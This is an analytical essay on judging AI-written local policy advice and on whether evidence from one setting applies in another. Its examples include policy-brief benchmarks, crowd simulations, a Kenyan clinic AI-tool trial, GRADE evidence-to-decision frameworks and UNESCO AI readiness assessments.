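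The blind ranking is a strength of the study, but the way the recommendations were prepared may have favoured DeepSeek-R1. The human authors had written paragraphs, while the models wrote bullet points. To hide this difference, Ke and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, one of the models being ranked, condense the human recommendations, and a separate group of experts checked that the meaning had not changed. Even an accurate summary can drop an explanation of why a measure would work in a particular province.

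Ke and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o partly to training on local material. Their comparison can't establish this because the models differ in other ways. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and GPT-4o isn't. Comparing several reasoning models from each country would be a fairer test.

Specific proposals can also look more practical than they are. DeepSeek-R1 added its own feasibility assessment to the plan for delivery riders, describing the fiscal cost as "controllable" and predicting little social resistance. The study's procedure does not include checking such claims or the figures in the proposals. A criterion that rewards detail would score an invented contribution rate as highly as one calculated from local wages.

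### Good writing and usable advice

A newer dataset shows how much writing quality can differ from the usefulness of the advice. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, collected almost 500 recommendations from 110 British and American reports on care homes, children's services and serious incidents involving children. Two people extracted the evidence behind each recommendation, and language models used that evidence to write their own.

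Experts scored GPT-4o's recommendations above 2.7 out of 3 on average for fluency, coherence and relevance to the evidence. But they judged only about 60% to be actionable, meaning an organisation could put them into practice as part of a policy. A manager who chose recommendations by how well they read would therefore accept many that are not actionable.

The 60% figure is hard to judge because the experts didn't rate the original human recommendations in the same way. Edwards and colleagues also left for future work whether a recommendation is feasible in a particular institution and sensitive to the policy context. The share that would work in a given care home could well be lower than 60%.

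The team also looked for an automatic substitute for the experts, testing measures of similar wording and AI judges, but no score correlated above 0.5 with the experts' views on how closely a recommendation matched the human one. Even a perfect substitute would measure only resemblance to the human recommendation, which is a poor goal if that recommendation was weak.

*Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on a related task, turning a scientific paper into a short brief for policymakers. It used 85 papers whose authors had also published a brief. The models' briefs commonly left out important content, invented claims, used an unsuitable tone or made vague recommendations.

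One paper found that the most ambitious national plans would remove an extra 0.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030 and 1.9 billion by 2050. The authors' brief gave both figures, but the findings section of GPT-4o's brief left them out. In a brief on another paper, a smaller model included recommendations for public ownership and progressive taxes, which that paper doesn't propose.

Wu and colleagues call the missing figures a failure of "contextual depth", but by context they mean the paper's own findings, methods and background. A brief could include all of these and still recommend something a city has no power to do, so an evaluator of local advice has to check it against both the evidence and local conditions.

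*Sci2Pol* also shows how an overall score can mislead an agency choosing a model. Extra training on 639 examples raised the average score of Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, from 71.4 to 73.4. Its score for summarising passages rose by almost 12 points, but its score for writing briefs and their sections fell from 84.8 to 81.5, so an agency that wanted briefs would have done better with the original model.

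### Rough drafts for people who know the place

A model's output can be useful even when it is wrong, if people who know the place can correct it. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) spent 16 months developing a simulation with five emergency planners at a university.

In the first version, 100 simulated students discussed a lockdown announcement online. The planners cared about misinformation but had no way to check whether real students would behave like this. The researchers therefore switched to the annual graduation ceremony, which they could watch.

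The next version simulated 500 students leaving a stadium. The planners immediately noticed what was missing, including aisles, bottlenecks, people with mobility needs and the volunteers who direct the crowd. After the researchers added these and increased the crowd to 3,000, the planners began using recordings of the simulation to train volunteers.

In May 2025, the researchers attended the real ceremony. More than half of the people there were students' families and friends, and the worst crowding was near the family seats as students tried to find them. None of the simulations had included families, though experienced planners had reviewed them.

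The final version had about 13,000 agents, including families. In a simulated weather emergency, opening an unused exit cut the time it took 80% of people to leave by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The planners sent the exit proposal to a feasibility review. They immediately adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different kinds of emergency. They also pointed out that the police take charge during a bomb threat, which limits what the university can change.

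The simulation's largest benefit therefore came from a change the planners couldn't make alone. The 23% figure is also untested, because the ceremony the researchers watched ended normally. The study covers one university and has no comparison with planners working without a simulation, so it can't show that language models were necessary. A careful count of the crowd might also have revealed the families. But Li and colleagues give good evidence that a flawed draft can prompt people to mention things they hadn't thought to explain.

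Climate policy offers another use for drafts. Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, had GPT-4 fill in a table that scores local policies on criteria such as health, community and access to services. Few towns have the time or expertise to create such a table from nothing. A standard method called TOPSIS then ranked the policies by how close they came to an ideal policy and how far they were from the worst one:

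closeness = distance from worst ÷ (distance from worst + distance from ideal)

Under TOPSIS, a policy 6 units from the worst and 2 from the ideal scores 0.75. The town would have to choose the weights, as with any aggregation rule.

The rankings from GPT-4's scores were in "rough agreement" with those from human scorers, who were mainly students and a few faculty members from the research group. This agreement is weak evidence about any particular town, because the students and GPT-4 could both be missing the same local fact. Bina and colleagues accept that their assessors could be mistaken or biased, and they offer the table only as a starting point for discussion.

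As with a model-written rubric, people may not notice what the table leaves out. A town could reduce this risk by asking residents for policies and criteria before showing them the model's list, and by having them score a few policies before they see the model's scores.

### A rubric for local policy advice

The problems in these studies suggest nine criteria for local policy advice:

| Criterion | How to check it | Problem behind it |
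|---|---|---|
| Assigns each action to someone with the power to take it | Ask the responsible office | The university's planners don't control the police |
| Gives a source or calculation for every figure and local fact | Trace each one | A model invented proposals in *Sci2Pol* |
| States the cost, the staff required and who would pay | Compare with local budgets and vacancies | GPT-4o ignored a shortage of care workers |
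| Explains who may object or lose out | Ask the groups concerned | DeepSeek-R1 did worse than people on likely resistance |
| States its priorities and what the choice gives up | Compare with the priorities the place has set | GPT-4.1 favoured immediate safety |
| Includes everyone whose behaviour affects the result | Watch the service or event | Simulations left out families |
| Suggests policies of its own | Ask before showing a list | The homelessness benchmark fixed the options |
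| Stays the same when nothing relevant changes | Repeat the question and reorder the options | Rankings of households changed between runs |
| Changes when a decisive local fact changes | Alter that fact and nothing else | Naming Johannesburg changed models' choices, for unknown reasons |

The criteria on legal power and sources are essential, so they should be pass-or-fail. Repeating or altering a question tests the system rather than one piece of advice, and an agency should do this before officials rely on the system.

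Suppose a model recommends the container flats in Barcelona. Under the rubric, it would have to explain that City Hall makes the decision and that an election is due within a year. It would also have to address neighbours' fears of gentrification and admit that the homes are temporary. Under the cost criterion, it should explain why the money wouldn't be better spent on permanent flats, since €24 million for 92 flats is about €260,000 for each 30-square-metre container home.

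People still have to apply the rubric. Several local experts should write down their own recommendations and reasons before they see the model's, and people who have been homeless should take part too. Experts from another city could judge the same cases to show how much local knowledge adds. Estimating the rate of agreement to within about 10 percentage points requires roughly 100 scenarios.

Nobody has tested this rubric as a whole. An evaluator could test it on past decisions whose results are now known, by giving the model only the information that officials had at the time and checking whether advice that scored well also tended to turn out well. The decisions would have to be more recent than the model's training data, which might otherwise include the results.

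## From evaluation results to policy recommendations

Advice can seem to fit a place even when its evidence comes from somewhere else. An official considering buying an AI tool for a rural district will often have results only from a city or another country. The official then has to decide whether those results apply in the district, and a more accurate score from the original test wouldn't answer that question.

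### Why a policy that worked there may not work here

In *Evidence alone is not enough*, Hardie and Cartwright (2012) distinguish two claims that people often confuse, "it worked there" and "it will work here". A randomised trial can establish that a policy worked where researchers tested it, but not that the factors that helped it work are also present elsewhere.

One example is class size. Smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee, so California introduced them quickly and on a large scale. The state then needed many more teachers and hired less experienced ones. Schools also needed more classrooms and took space from other activities that help children learn to read, and the expected gains did not appear. The support factors in Tennessee were enough good teachers and enough rooms, and California ran short of both because it moved so quickly.

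In another example, a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave poor mothers food or money and taught them about nutrition, and their children ate better. The same programme in Bangladesh achieved nothing. Hardie and Cartwright attribute this to a difference in who runs the family, which is the mother in Tamil Nadu but her mother-in-law in Bangladesh. The mother-in-law took control of the food but hadn't had the lessons. If planners had described the programme as "give food and lessons to whoever runs the family", they would have known to look for that person in Bangladesh. Hardie and Cartwright call this move to a more general description vertical search. Horizontal search is looking for the other things a policy needs, such as teachers and rooms.

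Both explanations came after the failure, when the missing factor is much easier to identify. To find it beforehand, Hardie and Cartwright suggest a premortem, in which planners imagine that the policy has failed and ask how that happened. They admit that tips like this have little theoretical status, and no method guarantees a complete list of support factors.

Cartwright's *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) states the requirements more formally. A result from one place is evidence about another only if the policy can play the same causal role in both, and if at least some people in the second place have the full set of support factors. Giving food to mothers didn't play the same role in Bangladesh. Smaller classes probably could have played the same role in California, but the support factors were missing.

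Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, turn this into a procedure. Planners write out each step from the policy to the result, list what that step needs and what could stop it (a derailer) or weaken it (a detractor), and plan safeguards against both. Their main example is a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados. A higher price might put buyers off because the drink is no longer worth the money, which requires them to notice the price and mind it. Or the price might remind them of the government's health warnings, which requires them to remember the warnings and care about their health. A planner elsewhere who knew only that such a tax had cut sales wouldn't know which of these conditions to check for. Manufacturers in the case study also found cheaper ways to make the drinks and so raised prices by less, a detractor that would have been hard to foresee.

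### From a city clinic to a rural district

Suppose a rural district in Kenya wants to use AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool in 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to work with or without the tool. The analysis covered 9,347 patients.

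Before asking whether the tool would work in the district, an official first needs to know which outcomes it improved in the trial. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits found better notes with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the tool improved notes and treatment plans, but no clear evidence that patients recovered more often.

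The next task is to trace the steps by which the tool could help a patient:

| Step | What supported it in the city | What to check in the district |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reads the notes during the visit | Every clinic used the same online record system | Whether clinics keep electronic records, and how often power or the connection fails |
| It gives sound advice | Penda built in local guidelines and stopped the tool asking for tests its clinics lacked | Whether those instructions suit the district's diseases, drugs and tests |
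| The person treating the patient acts on it | Trained clinical officers, with regular audits and feedback | Who decides on treatment, and whether they have time to read warnings |
| The patient gets the treatment | Patients could go on to a laboratory or pharmacy | Whether the drug is in stock and the patient can afford it |

Poor internet access alone could prevent the tool from working. UNESCO (2025) reports internet connectivity of 17% in rural Kenya and 44% in urban areas. Vertical search matters for the third step. In Nairobi, the tool advised the person who chose the treatment. If a nurse or community health worker makes that choice in the district, installing the tool on a visiting clinical officer's computer would repeat the mistake made in Bangladesh.

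Some steps worked poorly even in the city. Experts reviewed 1,000 serious warnings and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20% of the 1,000 and ignored 23%. Penda also watched clinicians at work and found that the tool had become too slow to be useful when many of them used it at once. Its engineers fixed this, but a district without engineers might have stopped using the tool.

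Agweyu and colleagues give reasons to expect either a smaller or a larger benefit elsewhere. Rural and public clinics have different staff, patients and equipment. But Penda's standards were already high, which left less room to improve. A rough formula shows how these considerations can offset each other:

failures prevented = failure rate without the tool × share of failures the tool can prevent × share of visits with every support factor

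The trial's best estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, roughly a quarter of the 20 expected. Suppose that estimate is right, although the true effect could be zero, and that every city visit had the support factors. Suppose also that in the district the connection works at 60% of visits and the right drug is in stock at half of those, so 30% of visits have both. With the city's failure rate, the tool would prevent 1.5 failures per 1,000 patients in the district (20 × 0.25 × 0.3). If treatment now fails for 60 patients per 1,000 there, the tool would prevent 4.5 failures, almost as many as in the city. The formula assumes that the tool prevents the same share of failures wherever the support factors are present, and that patients are at equal risk whether or not those factors are present. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, but the district can still use the formula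 to decide which numbers to collect.

The district can't settle the matter with a small trial of its own. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays could take more than 100,000 patients. Checking the steps takes far fewer resources. The tool can record its advice without showing it to anyone, so the district could run it this way for a month and count how often it recommended a drug that was out of stock. The district would need to protect patients' data as well as it would in normal use, and clinics without electronic records would have nothing for the tool to read.

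### Which judgements have to be local

Even a tool that would work may not be worth buying. Medicine has a well-developed method for getting from evidence to a recommendation, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) sets out the version for health systems and public health. A technical team summarises the evidence on each of a fixed set of criteria. A panel then records a judgement on each criterion and uses all the judgements to reach a decision.

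The panel first considers whether the problem is a priority, given how serious it is and how many people it affects. It then judges the good and bad effects, how certain the evidence is, and how much the people affected value the results. The remaining criteria are resources, equity, acceptability and feasibility. Applied to the clinic tool, the main ones divide like this:

| Criterion | What the city trial can tell the district | What the district has to judge |
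|---|---|---|
| Effects | Better notes and plans, no clear change in recovery, and no serious harm that reviewers linked to the tool | How often treatment fails now, and how many visits have the support factors |
| Resources | The language model cost about 4 US cents per patient | The cost of computers, power and training, and what else the money could buy |
| Equity | Little, as all the clinics were urban and private | Whether the clinics that can run the tool are already the best served |
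| Acceptability | Patients were equally satisfied with and without it | Whether local staff want it and patients accept software reading their notes |
| Feasibility | It ran in 16 clinics with technical support | Who repairs it, and who pays once the pilot money runs out |

Only the effects can apply to other settings, and only in part. The favourable number in the resources row can mislead because it comes from clinics that already had computers and an online record system. Patients' antibiotics cost about 15 cents less with the tool, which more than covered the 4 cents for the language model. For a district that has to buy computers and a record system, the language model would be the smallest expense.

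*Evidence-to-Decision Frameworks* (Meneses-Echavez, Alonso-Coello and colleagues, 2026) reports that some panel members confuse acceptability with feasibility. The problem is acceptability if a nurse has the tool but refuses to use it, and feasibility if she wants to use it but the power is off. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, since a generator won't help with her refusal, nor a training day with the power cut.

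Tunisia's health accreditation authority and its cancer society had a panel redo these judgements when they adapted European breast-screening guidelines. Kahale, Ouertatani and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual differences considered in the Tunisian ADOLOPMENT of the European guidelines*, report that the panel's 12 local experts reconsidered six recommendations in about three months and kept five. The sixth concerned an extra ultrasound scan for women whose dense breast tissue makes X-ray images hard to read. The European panel had advised against the scan in most circumstances, but the Tunisians considered either choice reasonable because they rated it better on equity and feasibility.

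This is encouraging for countries that can't afford to develop recommendations from scratch, but it doesn't show that local context rarely matters. The Tunisians changed between two and four judgements behind each recommendation they kept, so they often reached the same conclusion for partly different reasons. They had also seen the European panel's judgements before making their own, which may have pulled them towards the same answers. Local studies of costs and women's preferences were scarce, so the panel relied on its members' knowledge. The members were mostly doctors, along with methodologists and government representatives, and the paper mentions no patients.

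It is less clear whether the framework improves decisions. Meneses-Echavez and colleagues describe a study of 66 guidelines from 17 countries. Those that used such a framework got higher quality ratings, but the framework may not have been the cause, since careful organisations may be more likely to use one. A higher rating also doesn't mean that patients did better. Meneses-Echavez and colleagues want more evidence from Asia, Latin America and Africa, and warn that panels may give numbers more weight than interviews. That would be a serious fault here, because a counsellor's or nurse's account is often the only evidence about a local condition.

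### Writing the conditions into the recommendation

Under GRADE, a recommendation is strong if the panel is confident that the good consequences outweigh the bad, and conditional if it is less sure. Moberg and colleagues want panels to state the conditions that favour following or rejecting each conditional recommendation.

Panels don't always agree on the conditions. One World Health Organization (WHO) panel recommended women's groups for pregnancy and newborn care in rural areas with poor access to health services. It didn't explain why it limited the recommendation to rural areas, but Moberg and colleagues think the likely reason is that researchers had run the studies there. An earlier WHO panel had considered the same restriction and rejected it because women in towns can also be poor and cut off from care. Rural location was a proxy for poor access, so a recommendation based on access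 alone would have covered women in city slums and excluded villages next to a good hospital, although someone would still have had to check that the groups worked in towns.

For the clinic tool, a conditional recommendation might look like this, with thresholds that the district would set itself:

- Introduce the tool in clinics where the power and connection worked for at least 90% of opening hours over the past three months, and where most of the drugs it recommends are in stock.
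- In clinics that fail either test, fix the supply first, and name the office that has to do it and the date by which it must.
- Where nurses or community health workers decide on treatment, run a pilot, because the trial tested only clinical officers.
- Suspend the tool if staff ignore most of its serious warnings for a month, and find out why.
- Check it again whenever the supplier changes the language model.

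People in the district can observe whether each condition is met, and each condition has a consequence. "Subject to adequate infrastructure" would meet neither requirement, because any official could declare the infrastructure adequate. The last condition is there because Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results are specific to one version of GPT-4o, which has since become outdated.

Conditions can also do harm. If only well-equipped clinics qualify, the tool goes to the patients who already get the best care. The second condition therefore makes someone responsible for supplying what is missing. Support factors can sometimes be put in place first, as when California could have trained teachers before it shrank its classes.

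### Recommendations about AI itself

A rule about AI depends on a chain of steps, just as a clinic tool does. Suppose a country requires companies to report serious AI incidents within three days. The company has to notice the incident and decide that reporting it is safer than keeping quiet. An official then has to understand the report, and the regulator has to be able to make the company change something. Cartwright and colleagues list "People avoid actions they expect to get punished for" among the everyday principles that planners rely on. By that principle, a fine deters a company only if the company expects to be caught and made to pay. If the country is too small for its fines to deter a global company, publishing the reports might work better, provided journalists and customers read them.

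UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology is a way to find out which of these support factors a country has. It is meant to help governments carry out the agency's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which 193 states adopted. The Portuguese edition, *Metodologia de Avaliação de Prontidão* (2023), divides the questions into five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. Some questions require figures and others a description. An independent consultancy or research organisation conducts the assessment with a national team from government, universities, civil society and business.

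The most useful questions go beyond whether a policy exists. If a country has an AI strategy, the team also records whether the strategy has a budget, a detailed plan and a body in charge, and whether anyone has evaluated its effects. The legal section covers both the rules and the state's capacity to enforce them. The team should also identify whether an obstacle comes from politics or from a lack of money or capacity, because each calls for a different response.

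UNESCO's method produces a country report and a roadmap of suggested reforms, but doesn't rank countries. By November 2025, more than 70 countries were using it. In Chile, the assessment found that ministries coordinated poorly on data. In Senegal, it found that farming tools trained on data from French-speaking urban regions failed in the countryside. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) found that the country had no finished national AI strategy, that institutions' responsibilities overlapped or were scattered, and that laws on data protection and cybersecurity were still being prepared. It also found too little data to judge AI's economic effects thoroughly.

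These reports describe whole countries, so they are only a starting point for a district. Kenya's 17% rural connectivity is an average, and a particular clinic may have a good connection or none. The assessments also aren't fully independent of the governments they assess. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* describes a report that UNESCO developed with the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI programme, after consulting more than 600 people. Working with a ministry probably makes the ministry more likely to act on the findings, but it may also soften them. UNDP, the UN's development agency, runs a parallel series, and its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 completed country assessments.

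### Copying another country's AI law

A government with few AI specialists may copy a law from a country that has more, but the law can fail without the institutions it relies on. Suppose the original law requires an accredited laboratory to test every AI system used in hospitals. If the copying country has no such laboratory, hospitals must either stop using AI or break the law. If officials respond by accepting any certificate, the requirement no longer protects patients. Foreign suppliers can also ignore a regulator that has no staff, which leaves the law binding only local start-ups. Cambodia's assessment suggests a more basic problem, which is that a law giving duties to "the competent authority" achieves little while several institutions are unsure which of them that is.

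Medicine has long experience of adapting guidelines to local conditions. *The advantages and limitations of guideline adaptation frameworks* warns that even high-quality guidelines can be impossible to carry out if they ignore those conditions, and gives the example of recommending digital technology to a health system without knowing how people there use it. A law poorly suited to local conditions could do more damage than a guideline because it is harder to set aside. But this analogy doesn't show how often copied AI laws fail.

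There is also a good case for shared rules. Writing rules takes expertise that many governments don't have. *Strengthening guideline contextualization in the WHO European Region* describes WHO guidelines as especially important for countries with little capacity to write their own, as long as those countries then fit them to local conditions. The case is stronger for AI because the same model is sold almost everywhere, so fifty countries don't each need to test whether it will help someone build a weapon. If each country had its own law, companies might leave the smallest markets and could play governments off against each other.

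An unenforced law can also be worth having. The campaigners who went to India's Supreme Court over missing Protection Officers would have had a much weaker case without the 2005 Act. But they waited twenty years for the court's order, and this route works only where governments obey the courts.

The two arguments are mostly about different parts of a law. Countries can share inspectors and the rules that apply to a model wherever people use it, such as safety tests before release. Each country must decide who hears complaints, what a hospital must check before it buys a system, and which penalties its courts can impose. A government that copies those parts should first name the office, budget and number of staff for each duty, and delay any duty that has none. This is the same division as a shared core with local modules, and it carries the same risk that only the shared part will count.

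### What governments and companies have promised

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, developed its AI Policy Toolkit with Southeast Asian governments at workshops in Bangkok in 2025 and 2026. *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants wanted help with choosing priorities, coordinating ministries and deciding what to do first, and asked how to adapt the toolkit to different countries. They were asking for help with support factors more than with principles. Singapore, one possible model, relies on existing laws, adds voluntary guidance and testing tools, and revises them as it learns. This approach suits a state with capable regulators. A neighbour with weak existing laws would need to check whether its regulators are capable enough before following Singapore.

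At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, India's IT minister announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. IAPP's *Notes from Asia Pacific region* lists two commitments, which are to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, so that governments can see its effects on jobs and skills, and to strengthen multilingual and contextual evaluations. The Sunday Guardian describes the second as joint work on tools and benchmarks for languages and regions that existing tests neglect.

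*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the commitment on multilingual evaluation the first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy for it, but notes that it isn't binding. The word "contextual" is the more ambitious part of the pledge, because a company could translate an American exam into twenty languages and call the result multilingual, but it would be hard to call it contextual. The pledge is also about measurement, so a company could accurately measure a failure in Assamese without fixing it. Outsiders could judge the pledge by whether a company publishes its results for each place, says who wrote the criteria, and reports what it changed in the model afterwards.

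The Indian ministry behind the commitments released Inspect India Evals in July 2026. Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) sets out a shared goal that 60 organisations announced that September. They want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages today's models serve poorly to be able to use AI in their own language and voice. The work covers openly licensed language data, benchmarks to track progress, models and applications that any developer can use, and safe ways to reach people that protect their privacy and consent.

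Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Sarvam and BharatGen signed both the language commitment and the New Delhi commitments. The OpenAI Foundation signed the language commitment, while Meta, Gnani and Soket AI are not among its initial signatories. Karya, which paid the workers who wrote Samiksha's questions, is an initial signatory. Its participation gives the partnership access to people who already know how to collect test questions from communities, although signing doesn't guarantee them a say in what counts as progress.

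The partners plan to work out the coalition's structure and governance over the coming year. One important choice they still have to make is how to count the 3.4 billion. Counting everyone whose language a model supports would be quick, but it would include the Kenyan farmer who gets a correct diagnosis in Kikuyu and can't afford the treatment. Counting only people who could act on the model's answers would require local surveys and produce a much smaller number.
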